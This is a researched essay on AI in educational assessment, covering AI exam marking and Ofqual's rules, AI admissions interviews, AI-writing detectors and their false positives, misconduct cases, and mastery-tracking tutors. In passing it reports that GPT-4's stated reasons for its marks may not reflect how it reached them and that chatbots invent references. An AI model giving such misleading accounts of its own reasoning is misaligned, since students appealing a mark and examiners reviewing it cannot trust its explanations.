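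The committee's chair also asked him what he would tell students who have AI mark their practice essays. He had no objection, but advised them to check with an experienced teacher as well. This is sensible, but the students who most need a second opinion may be the least likely to ask for one, because a student who wrongly believes her essays are excellent has no obvious reason to check.

### Appeals and the other candidates

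Under an appeals system, a person reviews a result only after somebody has doubted it. The student, or someone acting for her, has to know roughly what mark the work deserved and think an appeal is worth the effort. The teacher in Lowell could compare the essays with their scores, but a student who remembers her exam only vaguely has much less evidence.

The cost of asking also matters. Texas charges for an unsuccessful rescore, whereas the school in Massachusetts reported its doubts during a period the state had set aside for this. Massachusetts also dealt with the cause of the problem. A Texas rescore that raises one student's mark doesn't by itself help another student whose essay has the same unusual feature but whose parents didn't request one.

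Bauckham regards it as a principle of natural justice that a student who thinks her grade is wrong can have a different person look at her work. He asked the House of Commons Education Committee what it would mean for all the other candidates if that person concluded that an AI system had marked one answer wrongly. The same algorithms would have marked their answers too, whether or not they had requested a review.

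A human examiner can cause the same problem. If she misunderstands part of the mark scheme, she may mark several hundred scripts wrongly, and a successful appeal against one casts doubt on the others. The exam board can have someone else check her scripts. If a single AI system did the marking, the doubt could extend to every candidate in the country.

On the other hand, an AI system's errors can be easier to find than human examiners' errors once somebody knows their cause. Massachusetts identified about 1,400 essays out of 750,000 and had them rescored within weeks. It would be hard to find every script on which hundreds of tired examiners had made the same mistake. So Bauckham's question is a strong argument against AI marking that nobody can explain or re-run, but a weaker one against a system whose operators keep good records and are willing to re-mark everybody affected.

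Exam boards could act on this without waiting for better AI. They could treat each successful appeal as a sign that other marks may be wrong, and check similar answers. This would help students who didn't appeal. It would also reveal marks that were too high, though boards would have to be willing to lower them.

### Why Ofqual does not allow AI as the sole marker

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark qualifications, to say that using AI as the *sole marker* of students' work breaks its rules. A sole marker is a person or system whose mark stands without any other judgement. When Ofqual (2024) explained its approach in a policy paper, the rule covered some 240 awarding organisations, which issued about 11 million certificates a year.

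AI can't be the sole marker partly because Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who marks work or reviews the marking, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains. Gateway, an awarding organisation, adds that the rule also applies when a school or college marks an assessment itself. This rule allows a teacher to use the software as she likes on ordinary homework, but she can't leave it to mark coursework that counts towards one of these qualifications.

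Ofqual also gives substantive reasons for the policy, which a definition alone can't justify. It worries that AI marking may be biased or inaccurate, and that nobody may be able to explain how AI reached a student's mark. Because exam results affect what students can do next, Ofqual wants evidence before it would consider AI safe as a sole marker. The ban doesn't cover computer marking where human experts set all the rules in advance, as they can for a multiple-choice test.

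Ofqual repeated its position in January 2026, when it published Williamson's working paper. In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post about the paper, Jo Handford and Williamson wrote that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". They were more hopeful about using it to check human marking and to train new examiners. They also argued that exams are a kind of social contract, in which students work for years expecting a trained person who understands the subject to mark their papers. They said an exam board shouldn't change that without students' confidence.

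The argument about explanations is more disputed than the others. Bauckham told MPs that a student should be able to ask why an examiner gave her a particular mark, and that this is difficult if the mark came from an "impenetrable black box". Some scholars reply that human judgement is opaque too. They argue that an examiner may not know why she gave one essay a 14 and another a 15, so it would be a double standard to demand more of a machine.

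Williamson discusses this objection and gives weight to Maclure's criticism of it. Maclure argues against comparing one person's mind with one machine, because people who make important decisions usually work within institutions that exist partly to catch individual mistakes. His example is the courts. In exams, examiners share a mark scheme, train together on the same scripts, and have colleagues who monitor their marking. A student who appeals doesn't need to know what the first examiner was thinking if another trained person can apply the same scheme to her work.

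This response is a good reason for having institutions around marking, but it doesn't by itself rule out AI, since an exam board could also monitor an AI system and have an examiner re-mark a contested script. The more specific problem is that an AI system's explanation of its own mark may be misleading. Williamson cites research on GPT-4 finding that its stated reasons might not reflect how it had arrived at its ratings. A student given such an explanation could use her appeal to argue against reasons that had nothing to do with her mark.

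The rule also leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Williamson writes in one passage that AI may not be the "sole or primary marker", which seems to exclude the Massachusetts design, where AI alone scores nine essays in ten. But she also calls the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability an open regulatory question. She asks, for example, whether statisticians monitoring the overall pattern of marks, without reading any scripts, would count as human review. That would be hard to justify as a review of an individual student's mark, because a mark can be badly wrong while the overall pattern looks normal.

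### The 2026 update and the industry's reply

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026. The new summary gives more space to the possible benefits of AI, including efficiency, productivity and growth in the sector. The basic approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, the British association for teachers of deaf children. Ofqual says it will enable safe innovation, keep its rules proportionate and continue to manage the risks.

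Bauckham was less enthusiastic about AI marking in a speech that month, reported in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026). He acknowledged that AI was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy elsewhere in the qualifications system, but said it was "not actually as good as you might think" as a marker, because it makes mistakes and reflects biases. He added that it can go beyond the rules people have set for it, particularly in cases nobody anticipated. Unusual answers from able students are often such cases.

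The e-Assessment Association welcomed the July update but wants the sector to move "from policy to practice". It points out that exam boards have never relied on one person's judgement. They use second markers, moderation and statistical checks because examiners get tired and their standards drift. The association therefore thinks the question should be whether AI can make assessment more accurate, consistent and fair within a process that humans oversee, not whether AI is perfect.

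That is a fair standard, and it would be unreasonable to reject an AI system for making errors that examiners make more often. But the history of double marking supports adding AI to human marking much more than it supports letting an AI system's mark stand alone, which Ofqual prohibits. The association also has an interest in the outcome, since its members include companies that sell assessment technology.

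Both sides want more evidence from real assessments, and exam boards can collect much of it under the present rule. A board could have examiners mark a paper as usual and have an AI system mark the same scripts. It could then send the scripts where the marks differed most, along with some where they agreed, to senior examiners who don't know which mark came from the AI.

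## Who decides whether impressive work is the student's own?

Students sit most exams in a supervised room, so an examiner rarely has to ask who wrote a script. But a mark for an essay, coursework or a research project is poor evidence about a student unless somebody has established that she did the work. Universities can check by questioning her about it or by running the text through an AI detector, which estimates whether AI wrote it.

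### Caltech's AI interviews

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) admitted fewer than 4% of its 11,400 applicants in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Uncover All AI-Generated Fabrications*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some applicants send in research papers, but it is hard to tell from a polished paper whether a 17-year-old designed the study herself or followed a mentor's instructions. InitialView's *Viva VIVA!* describes an industry of companies that charge teenagers high fees for research opportunities. InitialView records interviews with college applicants, so it stands to gain if the problem is serious.

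In autumn 2025 Caltech began using VIVA, an interview system that InitialView had developed with it. An applicant uploads her paper, and an AI voice asks her questions that the system generated from it. She answers on video without knowing the questions in advance. Kaleem and Gecker (2026), in *How AI is being used in the college admission process*, compare the interview to a dissertation defence. They report that VIVA helped screen roughly 10% of recent early applicants, and that faculty and admissions officers reviewed the recordings.

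In *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025), Ashley Pallie, who runs undergraduate admissions at Caltech, says the reviewers want to know whether the applicant can "claim this research intellectually" and whether there is "a level of joy" around the project. The first can be judged from what the applicant says, but the second depends much more on how the applicant comes across on camera, and a student who loves a project may not show it when talking to a computer.

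People make the admissions decisions. According to Caltech's *How We Review*, two admissions officers read each application and make a recommendation, and the most competitive ones go on to the faculty. But the AI system chooses the interview questions, and a professor who watches the recording later can't ask the follow-up question that would settle her doubts. (Asia Business Daily has faculty taking part in the interviews themselves, which would solve this, but the earlier reports describe them reviewing recordings.)

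The accuracy of the interviews is unknown. InitialView claims that students who didn't do the work clearly can't answer the questions, but it gives no error rates. To measure them, it could interview students whose teachers had watched them do their projects, along with students who had spent a week studying somebody else's paper. Reviewers who didn't know which students were in which group would then try to tell them apart.

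InitialView also says that most students who struggle through an interview don't send it to colleges and have second thoughts about including the research at all. The company presents this as a sign that the system works. Some of these students have probably dropped a false claim, but others may be honest students who froze. Colleges never see those recordings, so they can't tell how many honest students they lose this way.

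By August 2026 Caltech was also asking applicants for evidence of their activities, such as photographs, emails or articles in a school newspaper. A four-person task force examines the fonts and signatures on competition certificates, and contacts organisers and school counsellors. Caltech had set it up two years earlier after anonymous tips about false credentials. These checks can confirm that a student won a prize or belonged to a club, even if she interviews badly. They are probably easier to satisfy for students whose school has a newspaper and a counsellor with time to answer emails.

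### What an interview can and can't establish

An interview is fairly good evidence that a student understands the work, but much weaker evidence that she thought of it. Two applicants might submit similar papers on river pollution. One noticed dead fish near a car wash and decided to sample on either side of it. The other's mentor told her where to sample and explained why. After six months on the project, both can explain the choice equally well.

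Asking what went wrong may help, because someone who did the work usually remembers a failed attempt that the paper leaves out. But a well-coached impostor could learn some failed attempts, and the mentored student also has some to describe. Telling the mentored applicant from the other may not matter much to a college that wants capable students, since both can reason about the work without help. It matters more if the college treats the paper as a sign of unusual originality.

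A poor interview is harder to interpret than a good one. The student may not have done the work, or she may be nervous or have finished the project a year ago and forgotten the details. A disability that affects speech or listening can make her answers slow or incomplete, and so can working in a second language, since a student who spent months writing her paper with a dictionary has only seconds to answer aloud. A college could reduce these problems by offering the questions in writing, allowing extra time, or having a person repeat an interview that went badly, but it would lose some of the surprise that makes the interview hard to fake.

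### How AI detectors reach a score

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three groups. The simplest measure how predictable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a detector can go through a finished text and record the probability of each word the writer actually used. A common summary of these probabilities is *perplexity*. For a text of *N* words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

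perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If every word in a text had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, as though the writer had chosen among ten equally likely words each time. AI-generated text tends to have low perplexity because models usually generate likely words. Human prose full of common words and stock phrases can also have low perplexity.

Detectors in the second group also use language model probabilities, but in more elaborate ways, such as comparing the probabilities from two models. The third group consists of classifiers, which developers train on large collections of human and AI text. A classifier learns whatever separates the two collections, which may include style as well as origin.

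Turnitin, the company behind the plagiarism checker that many universities use, added an AI detector in 2023. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that the detector scores sentences and groups of sentences, and flags those that reach a confidence threshold of 98%. A report of "40%" therefore means that the detector flagged 40% of the text, not that there is a 40% chance the student cheated. The 98% figure also doesn't measure how often the detector flags honest students, and Melbourne was asking for more detail about how Turnitin calculates it.

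### How often detectors are wrong

An AI detector's false positives are human-written texts that it labels as AI-generated. Researchers can measure them most reliably on texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because people almost certainly wrote those texts.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant submitted at least five essays. The commercial detector GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 0.8% of those who applied before ChatGPT's release, and its competitor Pangram did so for 0.3%.

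The GPTZero figure includes only essays that the tool labelled "AI written" with high confidence. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts, the false-positive rate per essay was about ten times as high. A university that investigates every "mixed" result is therefore using a much less accurate test than the headline figure suggests.

Other recent tests of GPTZero and Pangram also found few false positives. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human-written texts through both detectors and found no false positives, though that sample is too small to rule out a rate of about 1.5%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found none among research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

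Freely available detectors can be far worse. Park and colleagues tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after a professional editor had worked on them. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, these are the false-positive rates of five of the detectors:

| Detector | Original manuscript | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
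| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Log-rank flagged everything, so its results were uninformative. The researchers used the detectors' standard settings. Better settings might have helped, but a lecturer who tries a free detector will probably use the standard ones too. The same editing made some detectors more likely to flag a text and others less likely, although the author and the content hadn't changed. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

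### Non-native writers

Much of the concern about detectors goes back to a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces. The researchers tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

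Perplexity seemed to explain the difference. The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, and more American essays after they had it simplify the vocabulary. A non-native writer could therefore make her essay less likely to be flagged as AI-written by having ChatGPT enrich its vocabulary.

People still cite this finding as though it described current detectors. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, relies on it to argue that UK universities should stop using detectors as their main evidence of misconduct. But Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. GPTZero made so few errors that they could have missed a small difference, but not one as large as Liang's. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native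 writers' essays in Czech were on average less predictable than native speakers', the reverse of the English pattern.

The bias therefore seems to depend on the detector and the language. Turnitin's detector, which features in most of the disputes described below, could still be biased, because neither the studies of GPTZero and Pangram nor Park and colleagues tested it. A university that uses Turnitin would need evidence about that detector, preferably from its own students' work before 2022.

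### Permitted help and determined cheating

A detector that rarely flags untouched human writing may still flag a student's work if the student used a little AI help. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on human-written abstracts that an AI system had lightly edited. Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of them, depending on the period they came from, and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 49%.

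Whether those verdicts are mistakes depends on the rules. Caltech's *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy* lets applicants use software such as Grammarly to check the grammar and spelling of a finished essay, but not to draft it or to translate it from another language. A detector can't distinguish between these uses. Checking spelling probably changes a text less than the editing in the study did, but students who accept every suggestion from a modern grammar tool may change theirs almost as much.

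In the same study, the detectors missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts after they were run through software that disguises machine-written text. A university that relies on detectors may therefore catch careless students, and some who thought they were following the rules, but miss those who worked hardest to hide their use of AI.

### Why a small error rate produces many accusations

Even an accurate detector will wrongly flag many honest students if a university uses it on every essay, because of the base rate, the share of essays that are AI-written. A university might check 100,000 essays a year with a detector that catches 85% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

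| | If 20% are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 800 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 4.5% | 37% |

If cheating is common, most flags are right, but 800 honest essays are still flagged. If cheating is rare, more than a third of the flags are wrong. A false-positive rate of 0.3% would still wrongly flag 240 honest essays in the first case and 294 in the second.

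The risk also builds up over a degree. An honest student who submits 40 essays, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, has about a one-in-three chance of being flagged at least once. That assumes the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. If a student's usual style tends to trigger the detector, she may face several accusations while most of her classmates face none.

Permitted help makes a flag much less informative. In the table, an AI-written essay is 85 times as likely as a human one to be flagged. But if the detector flags 40% of honest essays that students have lightly edited with permitted software, an AI-written essay is only about twice as likely as these to be flagged. If one in five essays from students who use such software were AI-written, about two in three flags on those students' essays would be wrong.

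### Suspicion without an accusation

Abandoning detectors doesn't stop readers from suspecting AI. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. When the officers leaned towards AI, GPTZero agreed with them 68% of the time. So roughly a third of their suspicions fell on essays that a detector with very few known false positives had not labelled as AI-written. (Some of the officers could have been right, since detectors also miss AI text.)

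The programme banned AI-written essays but had no system for detecting or penalising them. Yet in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for some 400 other facts about the applicants. For the average applicant with any such essays, the total was about 3.5 percentage points. Unmeasured differences between applicants may explain part of the gap. But in the experiment, officers also gave lower ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, and this held after the researchers adjusted for the essays' measured quality and whether GPTZero had labelled them as AI.

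An honest applicant whose writing reminds a reader of a chatbot would presumably suffer the same penalty. Because nobody would accuse her of anything, she would have nothing to answer or appeal. In a formal misconduct process, somebody at least has to state the suspicion. The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

### Nearly 6,000 referrals at one university

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents seen by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. The ABC's *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that ACU took six months to clear one of the accused, a final-year nursing student called Madeleine. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for graduate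 jobs, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get one.

The university says the ABC's figures are substantially overstated. It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. The ABC obtained emails and documents indicating that staff regularly relied on the report alone. A paramedic student whose essay was supposedly 84% AI-written asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

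The published figures are also hard to reconcile. ACU says about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI. If only about 600 referrals were for anything other than AI, it can't have confirmed many more than 1,200 breaches, unless some AI referrals led to findings that didn't involve AI. Either the documents' figures and the university's measure different things, or most of the referrals were never confirmed.

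The students had to do much of the work of clearing themselves. Integrity officers asked them for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that ACU says it has ended. The paramedic student complied to avoid the cost of repeating a unit. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, having known about its problems for more than a year.

### The Adelphi case

At Adelphi University in New York, a professor and an integrity officer each seem to have left the decision to the other. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported Newby for misconduct. Turnitin had rated the essay 100% AI-generated, and Newsday reports that Oelze also thought it didn't sound like Newby or any other college student.

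The integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, then sent Newby a notice stating that Oelze had found him responsible. Oelze was surprised and emailed Newby that he had expected LaCombe's team to consider the file and decide for itself, and that the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless he contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and LaCombe, who had issued the decision, rejected the appeal.

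Newby sued. In January, the judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). She held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation and that the university had broken its own rules. It hadn't let Newby choose his adviser, and an appeal to the officer who made the decision was not meaningful. LaCombe had also failed to consider two other detectors' results, which both rated the essay as human-written.

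Those two results were weak evidence of who wrote the essay. Even good detectors often disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and Pangram gave conflicting results for 118 of 1,000 articles. But an official who accepts one detector's report needs a reason for ignoring two others, and LaCombe gave none.

The ruling doesn't establish that Newby wrote the essay unaided, because New York courts consider only whether a private university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision. Newby's mother said that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs to have the detector's result overruled. His penalty was a plagiarism workshop, although a second finding could have led to expulsion.

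### Rulings in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) once their university has rejected their appeal. In July 2025 the OIA published six case summaries on AI, as Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reported. Five concerned accusations against students. Of these five complaints, the OIA upheld two, partly upheld one, and rejected one. The university settled the fifth by offering to reconsider.

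In the sixth case, an MBA student complained that their feedback was too generic and cited a detector's finding that AI had written part of it. The university replied that its markers used a standard template, and the OIA did not uphold the complaint.

The OIA examines whether the university reached its decision fairly and, if it didn't, leaves the university to decide again. One complaint it upheld came from a student with autism who had received a zero. The same software had flagged an earlier essay by the student, and the university had accepted then that no AI was involved. This time, according to the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, the panel compared the essay with the student's other work but didn't share all of that work with the student. When the university reconsidered, it found no misconduct.

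Recording what students say when questioned about their work takes very little effort and protects both sides. In the case the OIA partly upheld, an international student had told examiners about using Google to find synonyms, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA could see the difference because it had a full transcript. At Adelphi, Oelze wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, but Newby maintained he had said a tutor helped with his grammar, and they still disagreed about it in the court papers.

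### Who has to prove it

The OIA's *Casework note* states that the university has to prove misconduct, so students don't have to prove their innocence. The university must show that misconduct is more likely than not, a standard known as the balance of probability. Adelphi's rules set practically the same standard, so its failure was in how it applied them.

The standard alone protects honest students less than it seems to. In the example where 20% of essays were AI-written, more than 95% of flags were right. A panel relying only on flags could therefore find misconduct more likely than not in every case, and convict all 800 wrongly flagged students along with the cheats. It can tell them apart only by considering evidence about the individual student, such as her notes.

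Turnitin warns universities against using its score as the sole basis for action against a student. According to Aformeziem, the University of Waterloo in Canada went further and dropped the detector in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026. The University of Melbourne, which has kept the detector, objects in *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* to the assumption that a high score automatically leads to an allegation, and says it has processes to limit the harm from false positives. Keeping the detector is defensible if a score only prompts someone to look further, but ACU also says that it never acted on Turnitin's report alone.

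### Drafts and oral examination

Drafts show how an essay developed. The OIA advises universities to ask explicitly for notes and drafts. In the synonyms case, it criticised the university for not considering any, although the university's own procedures included asking for them.

In the settled case, a postgraduate's essay contained references that didn't exist. This is stronger evidence than a detector's score, because chatbots often invent references and people seldom do. But the student blamed poor record-keeping, and produced the real sources and earlier drafts of the essay. The university may have had good reasons to reject this explanation, but according to the OIA it hadn't shown what they were.

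A panel should treat a missing draft as much weaker evidence of cheating than a convincing draft is of honest work, because some honest students write an essay in one sitting and keep no drafts. But a student who plans to cheat can ask a chatbot for an outline and two rough versions, so the panel also needs to ask her about the drafts.

Universities often use an oral examination, or *viva*, to decide whether work is the student's own. The OIA advises them to focus on the content of the work, allow for the time since the student completed it, and ask how the student went about it. One university followed only the first part of this advice with an international student whose coursework Turnitin had flagged. The student said that the long delay before the viva had affected their recall, and nobody had asked how they did the assignment. The OIA upheld the student's complaint because the university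 had relied on the viva alone and had shared none of its evidence beforehand (*AI and academic misconduct*, 2025).

A viva can also settle a case fairly. Another student hadn't declared using AI to help write their dissertation, but told examiners that they had. The university considered this admission alongside draft notes and the student's written and spoken responses, and the OIA found its decision reasonable.

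When a university examines only the students a detector flags, an honest student with a poor memory is at risk only because the detector wrongly flagged her. Giving every student a short viva would remove that unfairness. The examiner would also be judging understanding, so a student who can't explain her own argument could lose marks without anyone having to prove who wrote the essay.

The main obstacle is staff time. Examining 300 students for ten minutes each takes 50 hours, not counting repeats of vivas that went badly. Aformeziem concedes that every credible alternative to the take-home essay takes more staff time, and thinks this is why universities turned to detectors. Recorded AI interviews could reduce this time, and Episcopal Academy, a school near Philadelphia, has piloted VIVA by having pupils hand in a recorded interview along with a paper. The teacher no longer has to arrange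 or conduct the interviews, but watching 300 ten-minute recordings in full would still take 50 hours.

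## What happens when software judges a learner and no teacher is involved?

Nobody is in charge of most of the judgements that software makes about learners. A mathematics program marks a boy as not having mastered fractions and gives him six more questions, or a chatbot tells a girl that her proof is original, without any adult hearing about it. A university that accuses a student of cheating, by contrast, has to assign someone to the case, even if that person does the job badly.

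### How a learning program updates its estimate

Many learning programs choose a learner's next task using an estimate of what the learner has mastered. A common way to calculate this estimate is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed and which the mathematics program Cognitive Tutor uses. The method assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it. It uses four probabilities for each skill: that the learner had it at the start (the prior), that a learner who has it slips and answers wrongly, that a learner who lacks it guesses correctly, and that a learner who lacks it learns it while working on a question.

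Suppose the prior is 0.40, the slip rate 0.10 and the guess rate 0.20. If the pupil answers correctly, the program divides the probability that he had the skill and answered correctly by the total probability of a correct answer:

(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

If he answers wrongly, the same reasoning gives:

(0.40 × 0.10) / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 0.08

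The program then raises its estimate to account for the chance that he learned something from the question. If that chance is 0.10, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to 1, so 0.75 becomes about 0.78 and 0.08 becomes about 0.17.

A program might treat a skill as mastered once the estimate reaches 95%. Two pupils with these settings would progress like this:

| Estimate after | Every answer correct | First answer wrong, the rest correct |
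|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 78% | 17% |
| Question 2 | 94.5% | 53% |
| Question 3 | 98.9% | 85% |
| Question 4 | (moved on) | 97% |

If the second pupil's first answer is careless, they need to answer only one extra question. Even a long run of wrong answers wouldn't lower the estimate below about 11%, and three correct answers in a row would then raise it back above 95%.

Overestimates of a pupil's skill last longer than underestimates, because the program keeps testing a skill only until it judges that the pupil has learned it. If a pupil copies three answers from a friend, the estimate reaches 99% and the program moves on to the next skill. Unless it schedules revision, it won't test the first skill again.

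### What the estimate leaves out

The basic method of estimating mastery uses only right and wrong answers, so it can't distinguish a pupil's own work from work done with help. Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* describes a study of about 27,000 Chinese high school students. Those who used AI spent less time on homework and did better on it, but their monthly test and exam results fell sharply, though about a fifth of students seem to have benefited. The biggest falls were among students whose homework patterns suggested that AI was doing the work. A mastery estimate based on that homework would have risen while the students' capability fell.

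A wrong answer is equally ambiguous, because the pupil may lack the skill, have flu, or have misread a word in his second language. The program's estimate of his skill recovers quickly once the flu passes. The language problem is more serious because it can affect every question the program asks. If it does, extra questions will confirm the low estimate instead of correcting it.

The estimate also contains very little about talent. The most common version of the method uses the same four numbers for every pupil, so a girl who picks up new skills from a single example gets the same learning rate as a boy who needs twenty. She will finish sooner because she answers correctly sooner, but both will end with much the same estimate. To find out that she learns unusually fast, somebody would have to compare how many questions she and other pupils needed for each skill.

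### When a teacher moves a pupil on

Teachers can overrule Cognitive Tutor by moving a pupil out of a section before he has mastered it. Israni, Pane and Sales (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, analysed the program's records from a large randomised trial of its algebra course. Pupils often left sections without demonstrating mastery and worked through units out of order. Moving pupils on early appeared to lower their scores on the final test, though the effect varied substantially between classrooms.

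The trial didn't randomise the early moves, so teachers may have moved pupils who would have done badly anyway. Israni and colleagues found that their result was fairly robust to unmeasured differences of this kind. The result is reasonable evidence against routinely moving pupils on early.

The average effect of overrides is weaker evidence that teachers misjudge what pupils can do, because it combines two kinds of override. A teacher may move a pupil on so that he keeps up with the class, without claiming that he has mastered the section. Or she may think he has mastered it because she has watched him solve the same kind of problem on paper, which is evidence that the program lacks. The variation between classrooms may partly reflect how often teachers had each reason.

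According to *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2017), the program also moved some pupils on automatically before they had mastered the skills, because they had reached the maximum number of problems it sets for each section. Some limit is sensible, since a pupil who hasn't learned from thirty problems may not learn from the thirty-first. But he probably needs someone to explain the idea differently, and that won't happen unless a teacher finds out that he hasn't mastered it.

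In 2018, Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven tested smart glasses that showed teachers information from a tutoring program about each pupil, such as who seemed to be struggling, while the class worked. In an experiment with 286 middle school pupils, those whose teachers had this information learned more than those whose teachers didn't. The gap between pupils with different levels of prior knowledge also seemed to narrow. The teachers could be useful without overruling the program's estimates, because they could use those estimates to decide whom to help.

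### Software in place of teachers at Alpha School

Alpha School, a network of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, in 2014, leaves most academic teaching and assessment to software. Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*, reports that it has about 1,500 pupils on roughly 50 campuses. Wexler, in *The Alpha School Debate*, explains that an app finds each pupil's starting level, which may be above or below the usual one for her age, and gives her harder material once she has mastered that level. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic work and much of the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking.

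This appeals to able children because a nine-year-old who is ready for algebra can start it without waiting for a teacher to notice her. MacKenzie Price, a co-founder of the school, has said she started it because her own daughter was bored. An anonymous parent who moved to Austin for the school reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025) that the family's children were mastering material about three times as fast as others their age. The parent credits much of this to the school's incentives and culture, and isn't convinced the approach would work for every child.

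Alpha calls the adults in its classrooms "guides". They motivate pupils but don't plan lessons or grade homework, and the job requires a bachelor's degree in any subject. For *‘What if I told you this school had no teachers?’*, Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson interviewed Jennifer Gabler, a former mathematics teacher whose three children have thrived at Alpha's campus in Brownsville, Texas. She said that guides do no academic teaching and encourage a child who is stuck to work out the answer, often using YouTube or Google. She would still like the school to have a teacher who understands the material. Alpha says that pupils also have access to qualified reading specialists and some other teachers.

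A guide may therefore have time to watch individual pupils, which many teachers lack. But a guide who doesn't know the mathematics can't easily tell when the software has misjudged one of them.

The software collects more than right and wrong answers. Carl Hendrick, Alpha's chief learning scientist, told Krudy and Miller that it also records how long pupils pause and whether they try to guess their way through multiple-choice questions, and combines this information over weeks and months. No teacher of 25 pupils could keep such a record. The record should help identify a pupil who is guessing, but it is less useful for telling whether a pupil who pauses for a long time is lost or has noticed a second way to solve the problem.

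The quality of the questions matters too. WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) summarises an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media, which found that Alpha's AI-generated lessons were poorly constructed and included illogical multiple-choice questions. Alpha strongly disputes these findings.

Bayesian knowledge tracing shows roughly how much a bad question can distort the estimate of a pupil's skill. Suppose a question is so confusing that half of the pupils who have the skill get it wrong. If the program had put the chance that a pupil has the skill at 40%, a wrong answer should lower that estimate only to about 29%. A program that still assumed a slip rate of 10% would lower it to 8%. The program could find the question by checking whether pupils who do well on everything else tend to fail it, but somebody has to run the check and read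 the question.

### Alpha's claims and its test results

Alpha claims that its pupils learn twice as fast as their peers and score in the top 1% to 2% of the country. It measures progress with MAP, a standardised test that millions of American pupils take. According to internal data that The New York Times obtained and Arshad summarises, 42% of Alpha's pupils met the goal of learning twice as fast in both mathematics and reading. In kindergarten to eighth grade, about half missed the goal in mathematics and about one in five missed it in reading.

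A spokesperson told Wexler, in *My Visit to Alpha School*, that "twice as fast" is an average and that Alpha doesn't claim it for every pupil in every subject. Most pupils could miss that goal even if the average is accurate. If four pupils in ten learn at 3.5 times the normal rate and six learn at 1.2 times, the average is about 2.1. Those six would still be learning faster than normal, so missing Alpha's goal doesn't mean falling behind. But a parent can't tell from an average whether the software suits her own child.

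Pupils who started behind were less likely to meet the goal. About a fifth of Alpha's private-school pupils scored at or below the national midpoint in mathematics in autumn 2025, and only 37% of that group had met the goal by winter. A teacher who can explain things differently would probably matter most to these pupils.

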